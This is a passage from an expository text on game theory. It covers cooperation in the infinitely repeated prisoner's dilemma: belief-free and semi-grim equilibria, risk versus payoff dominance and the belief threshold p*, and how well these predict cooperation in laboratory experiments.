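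| Ann defects once, then both cooperate | $22.25 | $15.50 |
| Best efficient equilibrium for Ann | $24.50 | $11.00 |

In the last row, Bob is indifferent between following the equilibrium and defecting from the start, so it is hard to see why he would settle for it when the equilibrium in the row above is available.

### Randomised play

Players can also randomise. Suppose Bob looks only at the previous round. He cooperates for certain after mutual cooperation, with probability 5/9 if exactly one of them cooperated, and with probability 1/9 after mutual defection. With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, Ann's total discounted payoff from now on, in normalised units, is 4 if Bob is about to cooperate and 1 if he is about to defect, whatever she does.

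This is easy to check. Take the case where Bob is about to cooperate:

- If Ann cooperates, she earns 1 now, and Bob will cooperate again next round. Her total is 1 + 0.75 × 4 = 4.
- If she defects, she earns 2 now. Next round is worth 4 with probability 5/9 and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.67, so her total is 2 + 0.75 × 2.67 = 4.

By a similar calculation, both of Ann's moves are worth 1 when Bob is about to defect. Since no strategy gives her a higher payoff, she is willing to follow the same rule as Bob, and the pair are in equilibrium. After a round in which only one player defected, they return to mutual cooperation with probability 31 per cent, move to mutual defection with probability 20 per cent, and otherwise have another round in which only one defects.

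Equilibria of this kind are called belief-free, because a player can find a best reply without any belief about what the other has seen. Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, define them by this property. They rest on the same indifference that made cooperation possible under private signals. Ely and Välimäki (2002), in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, used randomising strategies that remain in equilibrium under private monitoring to prove that patient players with accurate enough signals can reach any feasible, individually rational payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. In most other games, however, Ely, Hörner and Olszewski found that belief-free strategies are too limited to give a folk theorem.

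This equilibrium is fragile because Bob has no incentive to use the exact probabilities it requires. They must be 5/9 and 1/9 to keep Ann indifferent, but Bob is indifferent too. The probabilities also change with δ, so this is not a Blackwell equilibrium.

### Do people randomise?

Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, argued that people do play roughly this way. He analysed individual choices in four experiments and found that a rule he called semi-grim summarised them well. Semi-grim players cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and randomise otherwise. The title refers to "no reciprocity" because these players are equally likely to cooperate whether they or their partner defected alone, whereas Tit-for-tat players would defect after their partner's lone defection and cooperate after their own.

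The theory gives the pattern some support. In a semi-grim equilibrium of the belief-free kind, the probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation must exceed the probability after mutual defection by (g + ℓ)/(δ(1 + g + ℓ)). Probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so such an equilibrium exists only if

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ),

which is 2/3 in the running example. Matthias Blonski, Peter Ockenfels and Giancarlo Spagnolo had already reported, in 2011, that laboratory subjects cooperate predictably above this threshold. In a 2013 draft of the paper, Breitmoser linked the two by showing that the threshold implies a semi-grim equilibrium.

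The same choices yield different estimates of which strategies people play, depending on the list of candidate strategies. Using one treatment from a 2011 experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of subjects played Tit-for-tat, while Breitmoser estimated that 90 per cent played semi-grim. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tried to resolve the disagreement by asking people for their strategies directly. Their 124 subjects set a probability of cooperating in round one and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and a computer played these rules for them at δ = 0.95.

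Two thirds of the final strategies involved randomising, but no subject wrote a semi-grim rule, and only ten came close to one even with a tolerance of 25 percentage points. The most common kind of randomiser leaned towards Tit-for-tat. A typical one cooperated with probability 25 per cent after being exploited and 60 per cent after exploiting the partner, so these subjects did reciprocate. Of the 39 subjects who did not randomise, 37 wrote exactly Tit-for-tat, Grim or Always Defect.

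Romero and Rosokha then applied Breitmoser's list of candidates to the choices these rules had generated. Semi-grim came out as the most common strategy, at 35 per cent, although nobody had written it. They attribute the error to how flexible semi-grim is. Its definition leaves round one open, so it fits people who start by cooperating as well as people who start by defecting. It makes the same predictions as Grim and Tit-for-tat in rounds of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which made up about 80 per cent of the total. In the remaining 20 per cent it has a free parameter.

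This is strong evidence against reading the estimates literally, but it does not show how people play when nobody asks them for a plan. After a partner's lone defection, subjects cooperated 35 per cent of the time in the opening supergames, where they chose each move themselves, and 12 per cent of the time in the last stage, with written rules. Learning may explain part of the fall, and so may having to think through every case in advance. The slider that subjects used may also have encouraged randomising, since 99 of its 101 settings were random. But when Romero and Rosokha ran new sessions in which subjects first chose whether a rule should be random at all, most strategies still contained some randomness.

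Subjects seemed to be moving away from randomising, however. Between the two stages with fixed rules, 48 made their strategies less random and 24 made them more random, and the less random strategies earned more. Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later reanalysed 12 experiments and still found that cooperative subjects play semi-grim, differing mainly in how often they cooperate in round one. Many people are probably unpredictable after a one-sided defection, and the exact semi-grim pattern probably depends partly on the method of estimation.

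### Turn-taking in the laboratory

Turn-taking can be tested more cleanly, because under some payoffs it is an equilibrium and mutual cooperation is not. Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, used two games that look nearly the same but have opposite predictions at δ = 0.5. Fréchette and Yuksel later added a third game, at δ = 0.75, in which turn-taking pays more than mutual cooperation.

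| Game | g | ℓ | δ played | Smallest δ for mutual cooperation | Smallest δ for turn-taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó, first game | 1.17 | 0.83 | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Dal Bó, second game | 0.83 | 1.17 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Fréchette and Yuksel | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

Once Dal Bó's subjects had some experience, both players cooperated in 18.8 per cent of rounds in the second game, where mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, and in 3.2 per cent in the first, where it could not. One player cooperated alone in 28.6 per cent of rounds in the first game and 25.5 per cent in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Such rounds are not always turn-taking, since they also occur when a player hoping for mutual cooperation meets a defector. Dal Bó therefore computed an index that is 100 when exactly one player cooperates in every round and each does so equally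 often, and 0 when neither or only one of them ever cooperates alone. It averaged 12.9 in the first game and 7.3 in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but both figures are far from 100.

Dal Bó offers two explanations. The subjects could not talk to each other, and recognising turn-taking as a possible equilibrium takes more strategic sophistication than recognising cooperation as one. The payoffs may also explain the result. In the first game, a subject who cooperated first and then took turns could expect 80 points from the supergame, compared with 70 from permanent defection, a gain of 10 points (five cents). If the partner did not reciprocate, the subject lost 25 points. Cooperating first was therefore worthwhile only for someone at least 71 per cent sure that the partner would reciprocate. The partner who defected first could expect 140 points, so each had good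 reason to wait for the other to cooperate.

That explanation does not work for Fréchette and Yuksel's game, where a player who went first gave up 8 points and stood to gain about 30 if the partner reciprocated, ending up better off than under mutual cooperation. Yet with the standard random ending, subjects cooperated in 20 per cent of first rounds and 15 per cent of all rounds, where full turn-taking would have produced 50 per cent. Dal Bó and Fréchette see some signs of alternation in these data but think cooperation was too rare to judge. The test was also hard because subjects had just played twelve supergames in which mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, and had only six in which to find something new.

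Alternation is difficult partly because the game gives two strangers no way to decide who should defect first. If both cooperate in round one, neither has earned a turn at defecting. If both defect while waiting for the other to cooperate, they look the same as two players who will always defect. A shared signal could assign the roles. Dal Bó provided one, a random number on a screen at the front of the room that changed every ten seconds, but the subjects ignored it.

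Turn-taking is awkward to start even when the roles are settled, because the player who cooperates first knows that the partner will defect and has to accept the loss before finding out whether the partner will return the favour. By contrast, a Grim player who cooperates in round one loses out only if the partner turns out to be a defector.

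## The risk of cooperating alone as a selection rule

A Grim player who meets a defector loses once, in round one. Whether that loss is worth risking depends on how likely the partner is to be a defector, so we can compare cooperation and defection without assuming that players will settle on either.

### A stag hunt

Suppose Ann and Bob consider only Grim and Always Defect, and each picks one before round one. The whole repeated game then becomes a single choice with discounted totals as payoffs. Ann's normalised totals are:

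| Ann's strategy | Bob plays Grim | Bob plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 1/(1 − δ) | −ℓ |
| Always Defect | 1 + g | 0 |

With g = ℓ = 1 and δ = 0.75, the four entries are 4, −1, 2 and 0, which correspond to the $80, $35, $62 and $44 calculated earlier.

Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. Two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but one who doubts the other is safer going for the hare. Boczoń and colleagues credit Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners' other Dilemma*, with interpreting the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a stag hunt.

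In the reduced game, both players choosing Always Defect is an equilibrium for any δ, and both choosing Grim is an equilibrium if δ is at least g/(1 + g). In the running example there is also an equilibrium in which each player picks Grim with probability 1/3, and both strategies then earn 2/3 on average, or $50. If Ann thinks the probability that Bob plays Grim is above 1/3, she strictly prefers Grim, and if she thinks it is below 1/3, she strictly prefers Always Defect. Small changes in expectations therefore push the players away from this equilibrium and towards one of the other two.

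### The belief threshold

Let p be the probability that Ann assigns to Bob playing Grim. If she plays Grim, she expects p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ. If she always defects, she expects p(1 + g). Grim is at least as good if

p/(1 − δ) − (1 − p)ℓ ≥ p(1 + g).

Moving everything that contains p to the left gives

p[1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) + ℓ] ≥ ℓ,

and multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

p[1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)] ≥ (1 − δ)ℓ.

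The bracket is positive whenever Grim is an equilibrium, so Ann can divide by it. She should play Grim if p is at least

p* = (1 − δ)ℓ / (1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

In the running example, p* is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. The dollar amounts give the same threshold. Choosing Grim over Always Defect gains Ann $18 if Bob plays Grim and costs her $9 if he plays Always Defect, so she should choose Grim if she thinks the probability that he plays Grim is at least 1/3.

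Researchers call p* the size of the basin of attraction of Always Defect, because Always Defect is the better choice for every belief between 0 and p*. p* only describes what one player should do given a belief, although the name suggests a process that draws players in.

More patience lowers p*. With g = ℓ = 1 the formula simplifies to (1 − δ)/δ, which is 1 at δ = 0.5, about 0.96 at δ = 0.51 and 0.11 at δ = 0.9.

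### Risk dominance

Grim is risk dominant over Always Defect if it is the best reply to a partner equally likely to play either, which means that p* is at most 1/2. Setting the formula for p* at or below 1/2 and multiplying out gives

2(1 − δ)ℓ ≤ 1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ).

Collecting the terms in 1 − δ gives (1 − δ)(1 + g + ℓ) ≤ 1, and therefore

δ ≥ (g + ℓ)/(1 + g + ℓ).

In the running example the threshold is 2/3. The same threshold applies to the semi-grim equilibria that Breitmoser studied, although those use quite different strategies.

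Raising ℓ makes cooperation riskier without affecting whether it can be an equilibrium. The table keeps g = 1 and changes only the sucker's payoff:

| ℓ | Sucker's payoff | p* at δ = 0.75 | Smallest δ for Grim to be risk dominant | Smallest δ for a Grim equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $8.75 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 1 | $2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −$7 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | −$25 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.50 |

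John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who introduced risk dominance in 1988, argued for the threshold of one half by assuming that players do not know each other's beliefs. Suppose Bob thinks that Ann will play Grim with probability z. Ann does not know z, so she treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob will play Grim if z is above p*, so Ann expects him to play it with probability 1 − p*, or 2/3 in the running example. Grim is then her best choice if 1 − p* is at least p*, that is, if p* is at most 1/2.

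Their full definition adds a "tracing procedure" that adjusts these first beliefs step by step until they reach an equilibrium. The procedure works only for finite games. In an infinite game, equilibria can lie arbitrarily close to one another, and there may be no single path for the beliefs to follow. Blonski and Spagnolo leave the procedure out because they argue that, in this comparison, a player's best reply to the first beliefs stays the same throughout the adjustment.

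The gap between the two thresholds matters in ordinary economic models. Spagnolo and Blonski (2001), the first version of the same paper, found that defection often strictly risk dominates cooperation, and gave collusion between two firms that choose quantities as an example. Suppose the firms face linear demand and have no costs, and each produces either half the monopoly output or its Cournot equilibrium output. This gives g = 1 and ℓ = 0.5, so collusion is an equilibrium from δ = 0.5 but becomes risk dominant only at 0.6. An economist who checks only whether a collusive equilibrium exists would therefore expect collusion in some markets where each firm has good reason not to risk colluding alone.

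### Deriving the threshold from axioms

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reached the same threshold by another route. They set out properties that a rule for predicting cooperation ought to have, and showed that these leave only one rule. Breitmoser summarises the properties like this:

- Rescaling all the payoffs, or adding the same amount to each, does not change the prediction.
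- Cooperation becomes easier as δ rises.
- Cooperation disappears as the sucker's payoff falls towards minus infinity.
- Players cooperate when a score is at least 0, and the score is a sum of separate terms for R − P, T − R and P − S.
- T − R and P − S have the same weight in the score.

The condition on the sucker's payoff by itself rules out g/(1 + g) as the predictor, because that expression does not contain ℓ. Adding up separate terms rules out interactions between them, such as temptation mattering more when the sucker's payoff is low.

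Equal weights do most of the remaining work. For a player with belief p, the condition for choosing Grim can be rewritten as

pδ ≥ (1 − δ)(pg + (1 − p)ℓ).

The temptation gain has weight p and the sucker's loss has weight 1 − p, so the weights are equal only when p = 1/2. At p = 1, the condition is the standard δ ≥ g/(1 + g). *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) uses beliefs between 1/2 and 1 for players who can talk beforehand.

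It is hard to say why equal weights should be an axiom, since someone who thinks most partners are cooperative has no reason to worry as much about being exploited as about the temptation to defect. Breitmoser objects more broadly that the axioms concern stage-game payoffs and offer little insight into the strategies people would use.

The riskiness measure of Blonski and Spagnolo supplies some of the missing strategic reasoning. They compare a cooperative equilibrium with permanent defection by two losses. A player who defects against a cooperative partner loses 1/(1 − δ) − (1 + g) under Grim, which is 2 in the running example. A player who cooperates with a permanent defector loses ℓ, which is 1. Riskiness is 0 when the losses are equal, which happens at exactly the δ that the axioms pick out.

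The measure also applies to cooperative strategies other than Grim, all of which are at least as risky. Consider players who punish a defection for a fixed number of rounds instead of forever. A permanent defector exploits them each time they return to cooperation, so they lose more than a Grim player does, and the defector has less to fear. With the running payoffs, p* depends on the length of the punishment as follows:

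| Rounds of punishment | p* |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.49 |
| Forever (Grim) | 0.33 |

Two rounds are enough to make cooperation an equilibrium, but four are needed to make it risk dominant. Blonski and Spagnolo therefore predict that partners can be more forgiving when cooperation is less risky.

### Payoff dominance

The main rival rule is that players settle on the equilibrium that is best for all of them. One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more. Two Grim players always earn more than two defectors, so this rule predicts cooperation whenever δ is at least g/(1 + g), whatever the value of ℓ.

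There is a good case for expecting cooperation, since Ann and Bob both prefer lasting cooperation and each knows this about the other. If every textbook advised players to expect defection, Ann and Bob would both be better off if the textbooks advised cooperation instead, and neither would have a reason to ignore the new advice. It seems odd for rational players to be stuck with the worse of two self-enforcing conventions when nobody benefits from it.

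The weakness is that Ann must be confident that Bob reasons the same way. With the running payoffs and δ = 0.51, Grim earns her 37 cents more than always defecting if Bob also plays Grim, but $9 less if he always defects. Payoff dominance still selects Grim, even though a 5 per cent chance that Bob always defects is enough to make it a mistake. Bob faces the same payoffs, so he has reason to doubt Ann too.

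Robert Aumann gave an example of this conflict in 1990. Each of two players earns 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 8 and a lone cooperator earns 0. Mutual cooperation is better for both, but a player should cooperate only if at least 7/8 sure that the other will. The same choice can arise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If g = 0.5, ℓ = 10.5 and δ = 2/3, choosing between Grim and Always Defect is Aumann's game up to a change of scale. With the same g and ℓ, Grim is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3, but it is risk dominant only once δ reaches about 0.92.

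Harsanyi and Selten wanted a theory that would choose one equilibrium in every game. Payoff dominance alone cannot do that, because players may disagree about which equilibrium is better, as when Ann prefers to defect once before cooperating and Bob prefers cooperation from the start. Risk dominance can still compare such equilibria, since it depends on what each player would lose by choosing wrongly. In their 1988 book, they gave payoff dominance priority wherever the two rules conflict. According to Blonski and Spagnolo, Harsanyi and Selten did not fully agree on this, and Harsanyi reversed the order in a new theory in 1995.

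In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the prediction can depend on whether payoff dominance or risk dominance is applied first. If payoff dominance comes first, ℓ, the loss from cooperating alone, has no effect on the prediction. If risk dominance comes first, a large enough ℓ makes defection the prediction at any given δ. Laboratory evidence favours rules that depend on ℓ, at least when players cannot talk.

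### Small doubts about payoffs

Another argument for risk dominance assumes that players are almost certain of the payoffs. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such games, which they called global games, in 1993. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, summarises their results for two players with two moves each. If each player observes the state of the world with a small independent error, only the risk-dominant equilibrium survives as the errors shrink to zero.

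Suppose that the value of cooperating varies from day to day. On the worst days defecting is better whatever the other player does, and on the best days cooperating is. Ann and Bob each get a slightly inaccurate reading of how good the day is. Ann defects on very low readings and cooperates on very high ones, so she switches at some reading in between, and Bob switches at the same one. When Ann's reading is exactly at the switching point, Bob's is about equally likely to be above or below it, so she thinks there is an even chance that he will cooperate. She is also indifferent at this point, so cooperating and defecting must be equally good there against a partner who is equally likely to do either. Harsanyi and Selten based this 50–50 belief on the players' ignorance of what the other will do, but here it follows from their uncertainty about each other's readings.

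Repetition weakens the result. More than one equilibrium can survive, unlike in the one-shot case, because whether staying is worthwhile today depends on what the partners expect of later rounds. *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010) studies partners who can permanently end their relationship. When their information contains small private errors, each starts to doubt what the other will do, and the most efficient equilibria available under full information may no longer hold. The range of equilibria is therefore narrower, and the payoff of a player whose partner fails to cooperate affects whether cooperation can last. In *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024), a model in which one long-lived player builds a reputation yields risk-dominant selection in a repeated global game with exit.

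Chassang and Takahashi (2011), in *Robustness to incomplete information in repeated games*, asked which equilibria of an ordinary repeated game survive small doubts about payoffs. They showed that it is enough to check, after each history, whether the prescribed moves are robust in a one-shot game. That game's payoffs are those of the current round plus the future payoffs that the strategies lead to. For a Grim pair that has always cooperated, the one-shot game is the stag hunt at the start of this section. With g = ℓ = 1, the pair's cooperation is therefore robust above δ = 2/3 but fragile between 1/2 and 2/3, even though it is subgame perfect in both ranges.

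Chassang and Takahashi found that punishing only the most recent offender sustains cooperation more robustly than Grim does. Suppose that after one player defects alone, the offender must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. An offender who refuses must do the same in the next round, and if both defect at once when both are supposed to cooperate, they defect forever. At δ = 0.75 a victim's total is −1 + 0.75 × 2 + 0.5625 × 4 = 2.75, compared with −1 under Grim. If Ann believes Bob will follow this arrangement in later rounds, she prefers to cooperate even when she is sure he will defect this round, because defecting too would leave her with 0. With g = ℓ = 1 the arrangement is robust at every δ above 0.5.

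This protects Ann against doubts about payoffs but not against a partner who plans to defect forever. Such a partner never makes amends, so Ann loses 1 and then nothing more, as she would if she played Grim, and p* is still 1/3. The results on robustness therefore do not remove the risk that p* measures.

Players may also be unsure of each other's patience. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) studies this case. If Bob may be too impatient to cooperate, Ann counts the probability that he is as a probability that he defects. She will play Grim only if the probability that Bob is both patient enough to cooperate and confident enough that she will is at least her own p*.

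### Two strategies in place of infinitely many

One objection to p* is that its calculation includes only two of the infinitely many strategies Ann and Bob could use. In some finite games, adding a third strategy changes which of two equilibria is risk dominant.

Limiting Ann's own options does no harm as long as Bob really is playing either Grim or Always Defect. If she cooperates in round one, his first move shows her which he is playing, and she can then cooperate forever or defect forever, as Grim would have her do. If she defects in round one, a Grim partner will never cooperate again, so she may as well keep defecting. No other strategy improves on the better of the two. The objection has more force against the assumption about Bob. The table shows what Ann earns in the running example against partners of several kinds:

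| Bob's strategy | Ann plays Grim | Ann plays Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 4 | 2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 4 | 2 |
| Always Defect | −1 | 0 |
| Suspicious Tit-for-tat (defects first) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Punishes for two rounds, then forgives | 4 | 3.46 |
| Always cooperates | 4 | 8 |

Tit-for-tat makes no difference to the comparison, so Ann can simply read p as the combined probability of Grim and Tit-for-tat.

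The probability of Grim that Ann needs in order to cooperate first changes if Bob may play other strategies. If he may be someone who always cooperates, she has a reason to defect that the two-strategy version leaves out. Each percentage point of probability she gives to this raises the probability of Grim she needs by one point, so with a 10 per cent chance of an unconditional cooperator she needs a 43 per cent chance of Grim. Suspicious Tit-for-tat lowers the probability she needs. Bob defects in round one but responds to Ann's cooperation by cooperating in round two, when she is already defecting, and her gain then exceeds her first-round loss. If every partner who opened with a defection played this way, Ann should cooperate first however few Grim partners there were. In general, the gain exceeds the loss when δ is greater than ℓ/(1 + g), the threshold for turn-taking.

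Tit-for-tat also gives Ann a third option, which is to defect in round one and see what Bob does. If he defects too, she keeps defecting and has lost nothing. If he cooperates, she cooperates in round two while he retaliates, and both cooperate from round three. Against Tit-for-tat this earns her 2 − 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.5, only 0.5 less than cooperating from the start, and against a permanent defector it avoids the loss of 1 from cooperating first. Cooperating first is then worthwhile only if she thinks Bob is at least 2/3 likely to play Tit-for-tat, twice the probability that p* requires. Waiting fails against a Grim partner, who defects forever after her first defection. If Ann and Bob both wait, neither ever cooperates.

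The choice of cooperative strategy matters even more when players sometimes make mistakes. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber ran an experiment that sometimes changed subjects' intended moves at random, and risk dominance calculated for Tit-for-tat did not explain how much subjects cooperated. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data with Payback, a strategy similar to Tit-for-tat that can be an equilibrium, and found that Payback accounts for most of the support previously credited to Tit-for-tat.

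In more complicated settings, it may not be clear which two strategies to compare. Calculating p* requires one cooperative and one uncooperative strategy that players would actually have in mind. Boczoń and colleagues point to games in which the stage game changes during play, so the number of possible strategies grows very quickly. In such games, researchers have had to test several candidate pairs against the data.

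## How well that risk predicts cooperation in experiments

p* depends only on the payoffs and δ, so experimenters can work it out before anyone plays. If doubt about the partner is what holds people back, subjects should cooperate more often in games where p* is low. They should also stop holding back once something removes the doubt.

### Endless games in a short session

The random ending that Roth and Murnighan introduced lets experimenters study infinitely repeated games in a short session. When a supergame ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts another with the same payoffs and δ.

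Reinhard Selten and colleagues objected in 1997 that subjects know a session cannot go on forever, so cooperation should unravel from the latest moment the session could end. Dal Bó and Fréchette answer that cooperation would unravel this way only if subjects were certain that play would stop by some particular moment. They also find no sign that cooperation drops at the end of sessions with random endings, although it does drop at the end of games with a known length.

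Another worry is that subjects who may meet again could treat the whole session as one long game and punish defectors through later partners. Experimenters have paired subjects in three ways, one of which makes such chains of punishment impossible, and first-round cooperation was about the same under all three.

Researchers mostly compare cooperation in the first round of each supergame, because supergames differ in length and later moves depend on what the partner has already done. They also leave out the first few supergames, since payoffs and δ affect beginners much less than experienced players.

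### Six games with different risks

In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011) had 266 New York University students play between 23 and 77 supergames each. A lone defector earned 50 points, a lone cooperator 12, and two defectors 25 each. The reward for mutual cooperation was 32, 40 or 48 points and δ was 0.5 or 0.75, which made six games, and each student played only one. The last column averages over all the supergames in a session.

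| Reward | δ | Cooperation an equilibrium? | Grim risk dominant? | p* | First-round cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0.16 | 85% |
| 40 | 0.75 | Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 0.5 | Yes | No | 0.72 | 19% |
| 32 | 0.75 | Yes | No | 0.81 | 26% |
| 32 | 0.5 | No | No | 1 | 10% |

Subjects cooperated least when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, but making it an equilibrium did not get most of them to cooperate. Risk dominance did not guarantee cooperation either. With a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5, Grim is risk dominant, but subjects defected in the first round 61 per cent of the time.

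Among the three games where Grim is risk dominant, subjects cooperated more when p* was lower. The other games depart slightly from this pattern, as subjects cooperated a little more at a p* of 0.81 than at 0.72.

Subjects cooperated far less in the game with a reward of 48 and δ = 0.5 than in the one with a reward of 40 and δ = 0.75, as expected from the first game's higher p*. An alternative to p* is the distance between δ and the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium. This distance leaves out ℓ, and it is larger in the first game (0.42 against 0.35), which would wrongly imply more cooperation there.

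### The pooled data

Six games are too few to establish a pattern, and all six took place in the same laboratory with the same instructions. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from fifteen papers, covering 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. The table gives the percentage of subjects who cooperated in the first round.

| | First supergame | Seventh | Fifteenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation cannot be an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
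| Cooperation can be an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Grim not risk dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| Grim risk dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |

Less than half the subjects were still playing by the fifteenth supergame, so the last column covers fewer games.

In some games, cooperation is an equilibrium even though Grim is not risk dominant. Subjects in those games cooperated about as rarely as people do in a prisoner's dilemma played once.

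Cooperation varied widely among the risk-dominant games, around an average of 56 per cent. Grim was risk dominant in all three games with δ = 0.875. In the one with g = ℓ = 1/3, where p* is 0.05, 86 per cent of subjects opened with cooperation in the seventh supergame, compared with about a third in the other two, where p* is 0.29 and 0.35.

By the fifteenth supergame, in games where Grim was risk dominant (p* below one half), a p* lower by 0.1 was associated with roughly 11 percentage points more cooperation. Where Grim was not risk dominant, the estimated effect was much smaller and could easily have been chance. p* is therefore most useful for predicting cooperation when it is below one half, and above that one can expect little cooperation.

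The distance between δ and the risk-dominance threshold also predicts cooperation, and it is so closely correlated with p* in these games (−0.92) that the pooled data cannot show which is the better predictor. Dal Bó and Fréchette prefer p* on theoretical grounds. They also co-wrote the papers that supplied 73 per cent of the subjects, although their main results hold when they use only other researchers' data.

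### More than two players

A stronger test is to predict behaviour in games unlike those that suggested the measure. Boczoń and colleagues did this by adding players.

In their games, g and ℓ are equal, so call both x. Each player learns after a round only whether all the others cooperated. Cooperating in round one costs x whatever the others do. If all the others play Grim, it also brings 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability Q that all of the others play Grim satisfies

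Q ≥ x(1 − δ)/δ.

With x = 1 and δ = 0.75, Q must be at least 1/3, however large the group is. The effect of group size depends on how Ann gets from a belief about each person to a belief about all of them. She may think that the others will all do the same, so that her beliefs about them are perfectly correlated. Then Q equals p, the probability that any one of them plays Grim, and p* stays at 1/3. If she thinks they choose independently, all N − 1 of them play Grim with probability p^(N−1), and

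p* = (x(1 − δ)/δ)^(1/(N−1)).

For four players this is the cube root of 1/3, or 0.69.

To tell the two versions apart, Boczoń and colleagues varied group size and the cost of cooperating. In the $9 games, the payoffs were those of the running example, with "all the others cooperate" in place of "partner cooperates". In the $1 games, a cooperator earned $20 if all the others cooperated and $10 otherwise, and a defector earned $21 or $11. Subjects played twenty supergames with δ = 0.75, and the cooperation rates are for the last five.

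| Players | Cost of cooperating | p*, correlated beliefs | p*, independent beliefs | Cooperation in round one | Cooperation in later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 | $9 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 4 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 10 | $1 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

The measure p* predicted the two-player result well. Boczoń and colleagues had fitted a curve to the pooled data that predicted 50.0 per cent first-round cooperation at a p* of 0.33, almost exactly what they then observed.

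Doubling the group from two to four at the same payoffs nearly eliminated cooperation, and raising it from four to ten at the lower cost more than halved it. This rules out the correlated version, which predicts that group size makes no difference.

The version with independent beliefs did better. It predicts that two players facing a $9 cost will cooperate as much as four facing a $1 cost, and in later rounds their cooperation rates were similar, at 45 and 41 per cent. For ten players, the fitted curve predicted 16 per cent cooperation in later rounds, close to the 18.5 per cent observed. It was badly wrong only for four players facing a $9 cost, where it predicted 16 per cent and almost nobody cooperated.

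The agreement for ten players is less impressive than it looks, because p* is supposed to measure the prospects of lasting cooperation and these groups never achieved it. In those five supergames, nobody in a group of ten ever saw all nine others cooperate. The 18.5 per cent came from people who kept cooperating, at a cost of $1 each time, in groups where cooperation had already failed.

First moves did not fit the independent version either. Players in groups of four with a $1 cost cooperated on the first move 29 percentage points more often than players in pairs with a $9 cost. The gap was 32 points between groups of ten at $1 and groups of four at $9. In both comparisons, p* is the same for the two games, so a low cost evidently increases initial cooperation by more than its effect on p* would suggest. Boczoń and colleagues found more unconditional cooperators in the $1 games, and they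 note that concern for others could explain part of the difference.

They also tried a four-player game in which only two players had to cooperate for everyone to benefit. Subjects cooperated less than the pairs did, as the independent version had predicted. Success ought to be easier in this game than in a pair where both must cooperate, but the players have to settle who will contribute and who will free-ride.

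### Taking the doubt away

If the risk of cooperating alone is what stops people from cooperating, removing that risk should lead them to cooperate in any game where cooperation is an equilibrium.

#### Robots that play Grim

In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) replaced the human partner with a computer that always played Grim. They told the 100 students this, checked that they understood it, and showed them the computer's next move before each decision. The students played 24 supergames, four at each of six values of δ from 0.1 to 0.7. Mutual cooperation paid 75 points, mutual defection 30, and defecting against a cooperator 120, so g = 1 and cooperating is worthwhile only if δ is above 0.5. A player maximizing expected points would cooperate throughout the eight supergames with δ of 0.67 or 0.7 and defect throughout the other sixteen.

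First-round cooperation rose from 9.5 per cent at δ = 0.1 to 76 per cent at δ = 0.7, a much steeper rise than the pooled data on pairs of people would suggest. Knowing the partner's strategy therefore made subjects respond more to δ. Still, 24 per cent defected in the first round at δ = 0.7, even though they faced no strategic uncertainty and could expect 250 points from cooperating and 190 from defecting throughout.

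Just over half the subjects also made the mistake of cooperating at least once after they had defected, which can only lose money against a Grim player. Many others cooperated at first and defected later, apparently trying to guess the last round and take the 120 points before the computer could punish them. Duffy and colleagues call this "sniping". It makes no sense in theory, because a player facing Grim has the same choice in every round. Only two of the 100 subjects made the best choice every time.

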